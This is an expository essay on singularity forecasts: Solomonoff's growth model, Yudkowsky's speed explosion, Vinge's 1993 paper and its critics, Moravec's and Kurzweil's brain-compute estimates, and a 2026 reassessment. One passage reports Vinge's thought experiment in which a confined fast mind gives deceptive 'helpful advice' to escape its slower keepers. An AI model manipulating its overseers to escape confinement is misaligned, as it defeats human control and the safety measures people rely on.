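Ray Solomonoff, an American researcher who had studied machine learning since the 1950s, did that calculation. In *The Time Scale of Artificial Intelligence* (1985), he listed seven milestones in the development of AI, one past and six future.

| Milestone | What it is | When he expected it |
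|---|---|---|
| A | The summer study group at Dartmouth, the start of modern AI | 1956 |
| B | A general theory of problem solving | 1 to 50 years from 1985, more probably 2 to 25 |
| C | A machine that can usefully work on improving itself | 5 to 10 years after B, perhaps |
| D | A computer that can read almost any English text and use what it reads | About the same time as C |
| E | A machine near a human's general problem-solving ability, in the fields for which people designed it | A few years after C and D |
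| F | A machine with a capacity near that of the computer science community | About ten years after E |
| G | A machine with many times that capacity | About eleven years more |

Milestone E compares the machine with one person, and requires only near-human ability in fields such as mathematics, science and industry. F and G compare machines with a single profession, not with all of humanity. Solomonoff put the number of creative people who advanced computer science at several thousand at most, and assumed that ten thousand of the E machines would roughly equal them.

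This fills the gap in Good's argument. Solomonoff's machines match the research community because there are many of them, so he doesn't have to assume that a machine better than each researcher is better than all of them together. Only the first machine would be expensive to train, since the rest could be copies. Getting from E to F then mainly requires buying hardware, whose cost he expected to keep halving about every four years.

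### How the model reaches infinity

Solomonoff then asked what would happen if the new researchers worked on making computers cheaper. Let c be the size of the computer science community, human and artificial together, with the human community counting as 1. Let x be the amount of computing power that a dollar buys, also starting at 1, and let R be the rate of spending on artificial researchers. His two equations are

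dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = Ac

The first equation makes the community grow by whatever the money buys. Under the second, the percentage rate at which computing gets cheaper is proportional to the size of the community. Solomonoff set A at 0.1733, so that the human community alone would double the computing power per dollar every four years. If artificial researchers doubled the size of the community, the doubling time would fall to two years. Combining the equations gives

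dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R

For any positive R, c reaches infinity on a fixed date. Once c is large, its growth is roughly proportional to its square, almost exactly as population growth is in the doomsday equation.

To estimate a date, Solomonoff guessed that hardware with the power of a human brain cost $10 million in 1985. Hardware for a human community of ten thousand brains would then have cost $100 billion. If the price halved every four years, it would fall to about $100 million by 2025, when the model starts. Spending $10 million a year from then on would buy a tenth of a community per year at the starting price, so R is 0.1. With these figures, the model reaches infinity in about 2036.

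The middle column of the table comes from his equation with R set to 0.1. The last column assumes the same spending, but with only humans working to improve computers.

| Years from the start | Size of community, with feedback | Size of community, without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5.3 | 2 | 1.9 |
| 9.8 | 10 | 3.6 |
| 10.9 | 100 | 4.2 |
| 11.0 | infinite | 4.3 |

The feedback makes hardly any difference for the first five years, and most of the growth comes in the last fourteen months. An observer halfway to the singularity would therefore see little sign of it.

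The amount of money matters less than one might think. With ten times the spending, the wait falls from 11 years to about 4.5, and with a tenth of the spending it rises to about 21. (The essay's own figures, 4.62, 11.11 and 21.51 years, are slightly higher than its equation gives.)

Like today's modellers, Solomonoff didn't expect an infinity. He took its appearance in the equations as a sign that they break down as the date approaches. But he thought it very likely that the community would grow at least a hundredfold within the eleven years, which is his Milestone G. To convey what this would be like, he listed some products of the previous hundred years, including relativity, cars, aeroplanes, quantum mechanics, nuclear weapons, lasers and large computers, and asked readers to imagine them all arriving in a single year. He hoped the machines could explain each new technology to people and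 predict its social effects, and thought people would be foolish to use anything the machines could not make understandable.

### The four-year version

A simpler version of the model has become better known. Chalmers calls it the "speed explosion" and credits the argument to Solomonoff, but quotes the numbers from an essay that Yudkowsky wrote in 1996. Suppose that machines as capable as human computer designers take over the design of computers, and that each doubling of speed requires two years of work. The first doubling takes two years. The designers then run twice as fast and do the next two years' work in one year, then in six months, and so on:

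2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + ... = 4

This is hyperbolic growth, and the speed becomes infinite at the end of the fourth year.

This series does not appear in Solomonoff's essay, and his equations have no separate rounds, although people often describe his model as a sequence in which each round takes half as long as the one before. His equations describe a growing number of researchers, whereas Yudkowsky's designers stay the same in number and get faster. In both versions, better computers lead to more research, which leads to better computers.

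After ten doublings in the series, the machines are 1,024 times as fast, and about a day and a half of the four years remains. They would have to design, manufacture and install the next generation of hardware in about 17 hours. Faster thinking shortens the design work, but it does not by itself speed up the factory. If any part of the round has a minimum length, Ord's result about generation times rules out the infinity.

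On a mailing list that November, the economist Robin Hanson (1996) also objected that computer power is not the same as smartness and that Yudkowsky had not shown that a doubling takes two years of the designers' own time. Yudkowsky (1998) conceded much of this. He wrote that he had meant the series to illustrate positive feedback and did not consider it a plausible scenario, since nothing justified extending the doublings forever or assuming that AI designers would have exactly human abilities. Above all, the series left out nanotechnology, quantum computing and the possibility that the machines would become more intelligent as well as faster.

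### The assumptions behind the result

Solomonoff's infinity depends most on his second equation, in which twice as many researchers always produce twice the rate of improvement. Economists who study innovation usually allow for two things that could weaken this link. Researchers working at the same time may duplicate one another's efforts, and the remaining ideas may become harder to find. Ord describes a standard model with a number for each. The first, λ, is 1 if there is no duplication and lower if there is some. The second, β, is 0 if ideas do not get harder to find and higher if they do. When AI supplies the researchers and the amount of hardware is fixed, growth follows the equation from the previous section, dA/dt = kAʳ, with

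r = 1 + λ − β

A singularity occurs only if λ is greater than β. Solomonoff's hardware model behaves like the case where λ is 1 and β is 0, so r is 2. If duplication reduced λ to 0.5 and β were also 0.5, r would be 1 and growth would be only exponential.

Solomonoff worried about a bias in the other direction. In afterthoughts to the essay, he argued that multiplying a machine's capacity by n would multiply its scientific output by much more than n. Human scientists can share only what they can put into words, while the parts of one large machine could quickly access one another in complete detail. He therefore thought his estimate of the hardware needed to match the community might be at least three to ten times too high. He also thought he might have underestimated the cost of hardware equal to one brain by a factor of three to ten, so the corrections roughly cancel out. The first correction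 resembles Good's point about committees, and neither man had evidence for it beyond the slowness of speech.

The equations also require computing to keep getting cheaper, which Solomonoff considered the critical assumption. Until then, costs had fallen through a succession of new technologies, from vacuum tubes to transistors to integrated circuits. He could see enough new ones coming to cut costs by several more factors of ten. Beyond that, he admitted, the assumption rested only on "a faith based on performance of the past".

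Cheap hardware would still need a program that could use it as well as a person uses a brain. Solomonoff called Milestone B, the general theory of problem solving, the most critical bottleneck, and complained that commercial success elsewhere in AI was drawing bright graduate students away from it. His growth equations do not predict when Milestone B would be reached, because they apply only after someone has built a machine as capable as a researcher. There was also little evidence in 1985 that programs could improve themselves. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had failed to get their General Problem Solver to improve its own methods, and Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko, which had succeeded in several other fields, had not found good rules of thumb for itself.

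## Vinge names the technological singularity, 1983 to 1993

Good and Solomonoff had described how machines might surpass the people who design them. Vernor Vinge, who taught at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction, called this prospect the technological singularity. He added that people cannot foresee the world that would follow.

### A writer's problem

Vinge had written about enhanced minds since the 1960s. The hero of his 1966 story "Bookworm, Run!" is a chimpanzee whose intelligence experimenters have raised to a human level. The idea of a singularity came to him on a scientific panel in 1982, according to an interview in *Singularity*, an entry in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction. He reasoned that if anyone built a machine with human-level intelligence, the world would soon be very different. The result would be in some sense unknowable because "the creative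 impetus would not be from us". He first used the phrase "technological singularity" on that panel.

Vinge published a piece of about 900 words in the magazine *Omni* in January 1983, which he calls his "first in-print fling at the Singularity" in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*. He predicted that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then reach a turning point as hard to see past as "the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". His comparison is with the centre, where the known laws of physics break down, and not with the event horizon, which Yudkowsky later used to name a school of thought.

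Vinge thought the problem already troubled science-fiction writers. In his view, a realistic story set more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between, to slow progress enough that the world would still be intelligible. But a novelist's difficulty is limited evidence about what people can know, because a novelist has to decide what a character wants and says from one page to the next, whereas a forecaster may only need to know who is likely to win.

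### The 1993 paper

Vinge gave the full argument in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), which he presented that March at a symposium co-sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center. He predicted that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards.

Vinge based his case for a sudden speed-up on evolution. Natural selection tests solutions on living animals over many generations, while humans can test them in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that ran such tests at much higher speeds would be another step of the same kind. Vinge thus combined the idea that history accelerates with Good's ultraintelligent machine. He attributed the great jumps to the appearance of new kinds of problem-solver, whereas von Foerster and colleagues had attributed accelerating growth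 to the rising number of people.

Vinge considered von Neumann's remark about an approaching singularity incomplete because it seemed to concern only ordinary technical progress. Without superhuman intelligence, Vinge expected "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". He was following Gunther Stent, a molecular biologist who had predicted the end of progress in 1969. Stent himself had said that superhuman intelligence would overturn his forecast. In the later interview, Vinge was kinder to von Neumann, saying they agreed that the outcome was unknowable but differed about its cause.

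Tying the singularity to a cause makes it easier to recognise, since one can ask whether a superhuman intelligence exists. But someone then has to define "superhuman". Vinge named four routes to it:

- Computers become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- Large computer networks, together with their users, "wake up" as a superhuman entity.
- People and computers become so closely linked that the users count as superhuman.
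- Biologists find ways to improve the human intellect.

In the network route, people become parts of a collective mind. Vinge suggested developing software that would make teams more effective than their individual members, and regarding each team as a "combination organism". He thought the Internet was improving so fast that it might bring on the singularity before anything else did. He already gave the "group mind" of Usenet, a system of online discussion groups, partial credit for keeping the world's computers running.

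Whether a network of people and machines counts as superhuman depends on whether it is compared with one person or with an organised group. Such a network can surpass any single person almost from the start, as a university or an army does. Vinge recalled that an audience member at a 1982 AI conference thought this version of the singularity had happened centuries earlier. To bring about something new, the network would have to surpass what organised groups could already do, and the paper contains no measure of that. In a later talk, Vinge (2010) gave one reason to expect it. The human side of such a network can never have more than a few billion members, while the machine side has far more room to grow.

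Vinge had hoped that enhancing people would be safer than building AI, but found no clear evidence for this. One of his reviewers pointed out that enhancing individuals would create "a rather sinister elite", and Vinge worried that millions of years of deadly competition had shaped human nature. He also saw no way to stop development, because every advance in automation brings such a large economic, military or artistic advantage that a ban would only ensure that somebody else got it first.

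### Faster minds and better minds

The engineer Eric Drexler had proposed confining superhuman machines and examining their results before using them. Vinge replied with a thought experiment in which you are locked in your house by masters who think a million times more slowly than you do. During one minute of their time you would have nearly two years to think, and sooner or later you would come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set you free.

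Vinge called this kind of mind, human in quality but much faster, *weak superhumanity*. It is close to what Bostrom later called speed superintelligence. Vinge expected such a mind to burn out within a few weeks of outside time. At a million times human speed, three weeks would feel like more than 50,000 years.

*Strong superhumanity* would require more than speed. Vinge could not define it precisely, so he asked his audience to imagine a dog's mind running very fast, and whether "a thousand years of doggy living" would "add up to any human insight". At the same million-fold speed, the dog would live those thousand years in under nine hours, presumably without gaining any such insight.

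The dog example shows that speeding up a mind does not give it an ability it lacks, but it doesn't show that humans lack one. A dog cannot write anything down or learn from books, whereas a fast human mind could spend its thousand years building on its own notes. Vinge also allowed that a dog's mind might produce something different if someone cleverly rewired it before speeding it up. A weakly superhuman mind might use its extra time to rewire itself, so the weak form could lead to the strong one.

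This distinction is independent of whether a machine surpasses one person or all of humanity. A tireless mind running a million times faster than a person would put in as many hours of thought as about four million people on 40-hour contracts, but it might never have an idea that none of them could have had. A strongly superhuman mind might have such ideas even at ordinary speed. Vinge thought the strong kind would probably be a society of very competent components that exchange information far faster than speech allows, and that copy and merge parts of themselves. It might be hard to say whether such a mind, like Good's tightly connected machines, should count as an individual or a group when compared with humanity.

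### Between 2005 and 2030

The writer Charles Platt had pointed out to Vinge that AI enthusiasts had spent thirty years promising results within the next thirty, so Vinge gave specific dates. He said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

Vinge based his forecast largely on computer hardware, and the experts he cited disagreed widely about how much more powerful computers had to become to match the brain. At a workshop in 1992, most participants accepted the roboticist Hans Moravec's estimate that computers would match the brain's raw power in ten to forty years, or between 2002 and 2032. Some thought the largest computers were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power. Others suspected that single neurons did so much computing that the brain might be ten billion times more powerful than those computers. If computing power doubled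 every two years, a thousandfold increase would take about 20 years and a ten-billionfold increase about 66. Vinge's window is close to the majority's estimate, but it would be far too early if the brain was ten billion times more powerful.

Vinge also expected self-aware machines to arrive only after computers had become substantially more powerful than brains, because writing the software would probably involve many false starts.

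### Does prediction have to fail?

In 1998 Robin Hanson sought a closer examination of Vinge's claims than the usual wide-ranging conversations provided. As Hanson (1998) recounts in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, he invited 34 people to comment and 13 did. Vinge replied, and a two-week open discussion followed on a mailing list. Vinge was used to audiences who doubted that machines could match humans at all, but this time the most common objection was to his claim that superhuman minds would be unknowable.

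Vinge had compared people facing superhuman minds to goldfish facing people. Hanson answered that goldfish fail to understand us because they cannot think abstractly. People can, and they have general theories of language, logic and computation that apply to minds unlike their own. Groups of people also already understand and manage systems too complex for any one member, so humanity together might understand a mind that no individual could.

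Other critics looked for what would still be true in a superhuman world. The physicist Michael Nielsen started with physical law. As far as anyone knows, no machine, however intelligent, could send signals faster than light or perfectly copy an unknown quantum state, and mathematicians have proved that some problems take impractically long on any known kind of computer. The programmer Hal Finney observed that butterflies know nothing about human society but still correctly treat people as a danger. People might draw equally simple conclusions about superhuman minds, perhaps from the principles of selection. For instance, minds that copy and defend themselves should tend to outnumber minds that do neither.

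The economic arguments addressed how fast change would come as well as how much of it could be predicted. Bostrom expected competing superintelligences to behave partly as economic theory predicts, and thought that a good deal about the outcome could be predicted from their makers' values. The philosopher Max More argued that even a superintelligence would need money, cooperation and time for physical work, so he expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". Hanson thought that a single gain in intelligence would raise output once but not permanently speed up its growth. He expected later gains to be harder because designers make the easiest improvements first. Computers had helped engineers for decades without speeding up Moore's law.

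In his replies, Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson. His intuition still favoured the strong version of the claim, but he called a milder version "very credible", in which progress in a superhuman world would be different in kind from past progress and harder to understand. He had also come to take a less mysterious picture more seriously. The conscious part of a superhuman mind might be no deeper than a person, and the mind's advantage might come from unconscious parts that coordinated vast amounts of information, giving it extraordinary intuition.

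Vinge agreed that some goals would remain out of reach. But he doubted that superhuman minds would depend on human infrastructure for long, and he still expected a very fast transition, based mostly on analogy with past leaps. Hanson was disappointed, and concluded that Vinge's concept amounted to the claim that big changes will follow the arrival of superhuman minds, and that Vinge would not defend his more dramatic opinions about timing.

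The critics had the better argument about the strong claim, and Vinge's own 1993 paper supports them. In it, he urged people to choose the starting conditions carefully, because small things can trigger an avalanche. That advice is useless if people can't learn anything about what comes afterwards from what they do now. The milder claim is easier to defend, because physical laws rule out some futures without determining which of the others will happen. For example, knowing that a machine cannot travel faster than light doesn't tell anyone whether it will keep people alive.

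### Signs to watch for

Vinge (2005), in *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, advised programmers not to trust a trend line or any single grand projection. He preferred to imagine several futures and look for early symptoms of each. He had already listed some of these symptoms in 1993. Automation would take over increasingly high-level work until it produced true technological unemployment, radical ideas would spread faster, and the singularity itself would become a commonplace. He thought ideas that had once taken decades to reach the wider culture were by then taking about eighteen months, though he allowed that he might just be losing his imagination with age.

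The paper also describes the signs that would suggest the singularity was not coming. Hardware performance would start to level off in the early 2000s, because people could not automate the increasingly complex work of designing it. The result might seem like a golden age, but progress would end.

Vinge later decided that he had left out the strongest objection, that people might build hardware as powerful as a brain but never learn to organise it. In notes from 2003, which appear in *Technological Singularity* (2013), he put this as a half-serious law, "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", under which the most that software can achieve rises only with the logarithm of the hardware's power. Each doubling of that power would then add the same amount to the maximum, much as exponentially better computers brought steady gains in chess ratings.

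Vinge admitted in 1998 that he could not measure what software achieves. Even if the law held, progress would not necessarily stop. If software sped up hardware design in proportion to its effectiveness, as Solomonoff assumed for researchers, that effectiveness would still grow exponentially. Stagnation would require a further condition, which Vinge described in a talk for the Long Now Foundation, which promotes long-term thinking.

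Vinge (2007), in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, imagined an "Age of Failed Dreams" in which ambitious software projects fail so badly that no amount of money can hide it. Customers stop asking for better chips because nobody can exploit them, so manufacturers slow down and Moore's law ends without having met any physical barrier. In 2040, elderly enthusiasts are still asking where the singularity is.

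The table compares the symptoms that Vinge listed between 1998 and 2007.

| | Singularity approaching | Singularity failing |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Programming becomes more like teaching, breeding or growing | Engineers keep building systems step by step, and large projects collapse |
| Hardware | Improvement continues, and software uses it very wastefully | Demand falls and improvement stalls, except in simple parts such as memory |
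| Research | The best groups no longer suffer crippling shortages of talented people | Work in materials science stagnates for lack of better computers |

He regarded the software row as the most telling, since some large projects would fail in either case.

The rest of the 2007 talk concerns what might happen to humanity over thousands of years without a singularity. Vinge described a return to nuclear confrontation, a peaceful golden age with a smaller and richer population, and a "Wheel of Time" in which civilisation repeatedly falls and recovers. He found the wheel much more plausible than the golden age, and recommended self-sufficient settlements in space as the best protection. But he still considered the singularity the most likely outcome short of catastrophe. He also returned to his stronger language, calling what lies beyond it as unimaginable to people as opera is to a flatworm.

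### The window and the signs in December 2026

Vinge reaffirmed his dates in 2003 and 2010, and died in March 2024. As of December 2026, four years of his 26-year window remain.

The software sign has appeared most clearly. Vinge guessed in 1998 that people might describe the most powerful systems in biological terms within ten or fifteen years. In 2012 an artificial neural network won the ImageNet image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and today's leading AI systems are very large neural networks that developers train rather than program line by line. Demand for advanced chips has also grown, because AI developers have found a use for them. Both facts are strong evidence against the Age of Failed Dreams but weaker evidence for a runaway, since steady progress without one could also produce them.

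The singularity has become a commonplace idea, at least among the heads of AI companies, although an idea can spread whether or not it is true. The employment sign is harder to judge. Machines now do parts of skilled jobs such as programming and translation, but Vinge meant lasting unemployment rather than jobs moving to other sectors, and it can take years of data to tell the two apart.

The shortage of research talent has begun to ease in at least one field, mathematics. Genewein and colleagues describe results from 2026 that show AI can do work that would otherwise need scarce experts.

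## Moravec and Kurzweil count in brains, 1988 to 2024

Vinge's dates depended on how much computing a human brain does, and the experts he cited disagreed about that by a factor of ten million. The roboticist Hans Moravec made the best-known estimate for a single brain. Ray Kurzweil multiplied a larger estimate by the number of people alive. Together they expressed the thresholds for surpassing one person and all of humanity in calculations per second, which anyone could compare with a chart of computer prices.

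### From the retina to the brain

Moravec started from a part of the nervous system that he could compare with a program. The retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, detects edges and movement, and so do the vision programs that guide robots. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, used those programs to estimate how much computing the retina does, and then scaled the result up:

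1. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, each of which signals edges or movement in its own patch of the image.
2. The retina handles about ten images a second, which makes ten million detections.
3. A program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, or a billion a second for the whole retina.
4. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it takes about 100 trillion instructions a second.

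One hundred trillion is 10¹⁴, a 1 followed by 14 zeros. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec had compared numbers of neurons instead of volumes and arrived at 10¹³. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), he explains that he switched to volumes because neurons elsewhere in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina.

| Date of estimate | Operations per second for one brain | When he thought the hardware could exist |
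|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10¹² | In about ten years, for a few billion dollars |
| 1988 | 10¹³ | By about 2020 or 2030, for $10,000 |
| 1998 | 10¹⁴ | By about 2030, for $1,000 |

Between 1988 and 1998, Moravec's estimate of the computing power needed rose tenfold and his target price fell tenfold, but his predicted date hardly moved. Computing costs had fallen faster than he expected. Exponential growth also limits the effect of large errors on the date. If computers double in power every eighteen months, a tenfold error shifts it by only five years, the time needed for 3.3 doublings.

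Moravec checked his figure against Deep Blue, which did the equivalent of about 3 × 10¹² instructions a second, a thirtieth of his estimate for a brain. He thought it plausible that the world champion Garry Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, which would explain why he and Deep Blue were so evenly matched. But Moravec had no independent way to measure that fraction. If Kasparov could apply only a thousandth, the same match would imply a brain more than thirty times as powerful as Moravec had estimated.

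Moravec also allowed each neuron only about a thousand instructions a second, which he admitted was probably too few to simulate a real neuron. He was estimating what a very efficient program would need to do the same job as large groups of neurons. Copying the brain's workings in detail would take far more instructions.

Moravec expected intelligence to arrive later than the hardware. In *Rise of the Robots*, he predicted that robots with this much computing power would start to rival human intelligence by 2050. In 1998 he also thought AI research would have to wait for cheap machines, because nobody would tie up a $20 million supercomputer to imitate one person. But the same paper points out that a skill learned on a big computer can be copied to any number of smaller ones, which undercuts his argument. AI companies now spend billions of dollars on training because they can spread the cost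 over all the copies.

The price forecast has held up well. The Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024, performs about 2 × 10¹⁵ simple operations a second on 8-bit numbers, according to Nvidia's specifications. Epoch AI's *AI chip production* puts its price at $25,000, so $1,000 bought about 8 × 10¹³ operations a second, close to Moravec's target and several years early. This figure overstates what $1,000 bought, because an 8-bit operation does less than one of Moravec's instructions and the price excludes the rest of the computer.

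### Kurzweil's sum

Kurzweil's forecasts rest on what he calls the law of accelerating returns. Information technologies get exponentially cheaper, he argues, because each advance makes the next one easier to design. Kurzweil (2005), in *So what is the singularity?*, wrote that computing and similar technologies were doubling in power about every year. He thought the overall pace of technical change was doubling every decade, so that the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the pace of the year 2000. (A pace that doubled exactly every ten years would bring about 15,000.)

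He put one brain at 10¹⁶ calculations per second, enough to reproduce the function of all its regions, and acknowledged that some estimates were a hundred times lower. The date of 2045 comes from his book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015) reconstructs the argument, which fits into seven lines:

1. One brain does 10¹⁶ calculations per second.
2. All living people together do 10²⁶, with the population rounded up to ten billion.
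3. In the early 2030s, $1,000 buys 10¹⁷ calculations per second, or ten brains.
4. The world spends $1 trillion a year on computing by then, or a billion lots of $1,000.
5. So each year's new computers do 10⁹ × 10¹⁷ = 10²⁶, as much as all living people.
6. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 buys 10²⁶.
7. So each year's new computers do 10⁹ × 10²⁶ = 10³⁵, a billion times as much as all living people.

Kurzweil distinguished the two thresholds and called neither the singularity. He expected a machine to match an individual by 2029, when it would pass a Turing test by conversing in text so well that judges could not tell it from a person. He thought the computers produced in a single year would match all human brains in the early 2030s, but he said this would not expand human intelligence profoundly enough to count as the singularity. In the 2005 dialogue he called matching human intelligence "just the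 precursor". The singularity would come when machines had redesigned themselves so often, and so quickly, that people without enhanced brains could no longer follow technical progress.

Line 6 is the weakest. Getting from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁶ takes 30 doublings. To fit them into the roughly 13 years between the early 2030s and 2045, computing per dollar would have to double every five months. At the yearly doubling Kurzweil reported in 2005, this billionfold gain would take thirty years and arrive in the early 2060s. In the dialogue, he expected $1,000 to buy a thousand brains by 2030 rather than ten, but that would still require a doubling about every eight months.

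Kurzweil expected the doubling time to keep shrinking, and in 2005 he had some evidence for this. In Moravec's price chart, the computing a dollar could buy doubled every two years after the Second World War, every eighteen months in the 1980s and about every twelve months in the late 1990s. But the doubling time then lengthened. *The Singularity is Nearer*, published in 2024, reports that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing as when Kurzweil's 2005 book came out. That is about thirteen and a half doublings in eighteen years, or one every sixteen months. Yearly doublings would have multiplied it by about 260,000. At sixteen months each, 30 doublings take forty years, which would move line 6 to the 2070s.

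His nearer-term price forecast also ran late. He expected $1,000 to buy a brain's worth of computing, 10¹⁶ operations a second, by 2020, but the five H100s needed to reach that speed cost about $125,000.

### The 2024 version

In the new book, Kurzweil keeps both dates but describes the second differently. By 2045, he writes, people will have extended their minds "many millions-fold" by connecting their brains to computers in the cloud. In 2005 he already expected people to merge with machines, but he tied 2045 to an intelligence a billion times that of all humans. If ten billion people each extended their minds a millionfold, the total would be a million times today's human brainpower, a thousandth of the earlier figure.

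After the merger, when most of a person's thinking happens in machines, it makes little sense to ask whether machines have surpassed people. The comparison is instead between enhanced people and people as they are now. Kurzweil says he uses "singularity" as a metaphor for our present inability to understand such a change. He thinks people will improve their own minds quickly enough to adapt, so the limit of what they can understand will move outward as they become more intelligent.

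Kurzweil's standard for 2029 is higher than "human level" suggests. A machine that solved every maths problem instantly would give itself away in a Turing test, so it would have to hide some of its abilities to pass. He therefore expects any machine that can pass a demanding test to be far beyond the best humans in most fields already, which is close to the stricter form of the individual threshold.

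### The same sum in December 2026

The research group Epoch AI estimates the world's stock of AI chips, though nobody publishes a running total in brains. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* counts the chips in H100-equivalents, so a chip that can do 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations as an H100 counts as 2.3. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* reported that the total had passed 15 million by January 2026, and its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* put it at around 20 million that spring.

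The total has grown a good deal since. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reports Epoch's July count of the largest sites, built or under construction. They had the capacity of about 12 million H100s, or roughly 27 per cent of the world's deployed total, which implies a total of about 44 million. The true figure could be lower if the percentage covers only finished sites. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. Applying that rate to the earlier total of 20 million gives between 35 and 50 million by December, depending on when the total stood at 20 million. Forty million is a reasonable round number, and at 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second each, that many chips could do about 8 × 10²² operations a second.

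How many brains that equals depends on whose estimate one uses. Joseph Carlsmith, in a 2020 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations a second would be enough to do what a brain does, given the right software. In their 2008 study of brain emulation, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated that simulating a brain would take about 10¹⁸ operations a second for a fairly simple model of neurons firing and 10²² for a detailed model of their electrical behaviour. Models that included the brain's chemistry would need more.

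| Operations per second for one brain | Basis | Brains that the world's AI chips equal |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | Moravec, 1988 | 8 billion |
| 10¹⁴ | Moravec, 1998 | 800 million |
| 10¹⁵ | Carlsmith, 2020 | 80 million |
| 10¹⁶ | Kurzweil, 2005 | 8 million |
| 10¹⁸ | Sandberg and Bostrom, simple simulation | 80,000 |
| 10²² | Sandberg and Bostrom, detailed simulation | 8 |

By the first estimate Moravec published in a book, AI chips together have about as much computing power as the whole human population. By Kurzweil's figure, they match about a thousandth of the population, and by the most demanding figure in the table, only a handful of people. The count leaves out ordinary computers and phones, and chips rarely reach their peak speed in practice, but neither matters much when the estimates differ by a factor of a billion.

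If the stock kept growing 2.6-fold a year, it would reach Kurzweil's 10²⁶ in about 2034. His forecast of the early 2030s could therefore prove nearly right, even though computing has not become as cheap as he expected. If computing power per dollar kept doubling every sixteen months from the H100's level, chips with that capacity would cost about $4 trillion at 2034 prices, though AI companies already spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year. Growth may slow before then. Epoch AI found that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with roughly sixfold in 2023.

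The last step, to 10³⁵, is much larger. At 2.6-fold growth a year, the stock would not get there until the mid-2050s. An H100 uses up to 700 watts, so enough H100s to provide that capacity would need about 200,000 times the power of all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. In 2005 Kurzweil proposed a different kind of hardware, calculating that one cubic inch of carbon nanotube circuits would be a hundred million times as powerful as a brain. At that density, 10³⁵ would fit into a block somewhat smaller than the Great Pyramid, but no one has built such circuits.

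### Why a billion?

AI Impacts found it unclear why the singularity should wait until new computers are a billion times as powerful as all human brains combined, when equalling those brains might already transform the world. A billion might serve as an upper limit, by which point something disruptive should surely have happened. Kurzweil replied that equality would not be a profound enough change, which restates his choice without justifying it. His other definition of the singularity, progress too fast for unenhanced people to follow, gives a better reason to look beyond equality. But he doesn't derive the billion from it, and the same method gives a date in the early 2030s if new computers only have to equal all human brains.

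In lines 5 and 7, Kurzweil also compares the computers made in one year with all the brains in existence, when he should have used all the computers in existence. AI Impacts called this a minor gap because computers last only a few years, and recent figures support this. When a stock grows 2.6-fold in a year, that year's production makes up about 60 per cent of it. Using the total would have made his dates several months earlier at most.

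The gap between processing power and intelligence is a much more serious problem. Kurzweil argued that machines would use their capacity better than brains do, since they are accurate, can always run at full power and can share knowledge instantly. AI Impacts answered that having some advantages does not make a machine better overall. Kurzweil expected supercomputers to reach 10¹⁶ calculations per second around 2010. Japan's K computer did so in November 2011, but nobody had a program that could make it think like a person.

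In the 2005 book, Kurzweil called hardware "necessary but not sufficient", and expected scientists to find the software by figuring out how the brain works. AI Impacts pointed out that he had not measured progress on the software in years or compared it with progress in hardware, so he had no firm basis for expecting both to be ready by 2029.

### Curves without a knee

Kurzweil often spoke of the "knee" of an exponential curve, where slow growth seems to turn explosive. The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis objected in a 2006 review that an exponential has no knee. If something doubles every year and you plot it from 2000 to 2020, the curve seems to turn upwards around 2016. If you plot it to 2040, the bend moves to about 2036, and the curve looks flat around 2016.

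The objection also applies to Kurzweil's 2024 claim that people entered the "sharply steepening part" of the curve in the early 2020s. He could defend the milder claim that growth at a steady rate can still cross a threshold that matters to people, such as the point at which a program writes usable computer code, and that life may change quickly soon after. The date would then depend on the threshold, not on the shape of the curve.

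Modis also thought that growth in nature follows S-curves. He fitted one to a long list of milestones in the history of the universe and concluded that the pace of change was already close to its peak. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter was suspicious of such extrapolations too. He told *American Scientist* in 2007 that Kurzweil's and Moravec's books mixed good ideas with rubbish so thoroughly that it was hard to separate them.

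Kurzweil accepts that every technology has its own S-curve but, like Solomonoff, assumes that new technologies will take over as old ones level off. Moravec made a similar argument in 1998, with some historical support. Engineers had warned in the mid-1970s that chips were about to stop improving, but progress sped up over the next two decades. This is good evidence against predicting the end of the trend just because one technology is running out of room to improve. It doesn't show that there will always be a successor, and a chain of S-curves may itself form a larger S-curve that levels off. The longer doubling time since 2005 is consistent with the early stage of such a slowdown, but it could also be a temporary lull.

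### Charts that point to the present

One of Kurzweil's charts plots milestones from the origin of life to the personal computer. It shows how long ago each one happened and how long the next took to follow. Both axes are logarithmic, so each step along them is a tenfold change, and the points fall close to a straight line that heads towards the present.

Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, argued in *The Singularity Is Always Near* (2006) that such a chart would point to the present whenever someone drew it. This is almost unavoidable because the list stops today, so the gap between an event from ten years ago and the next one listed can be at most ten years. Suppose a historian remembers recent times in more detail and picks events from 1,000, 500, 250 and 125 years ago, and so on. Each gap is half the age of the event before it, which gives a perfectly straight line. A historian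 with the same habit in 1900 would have drawn the same line, ending in 1900.

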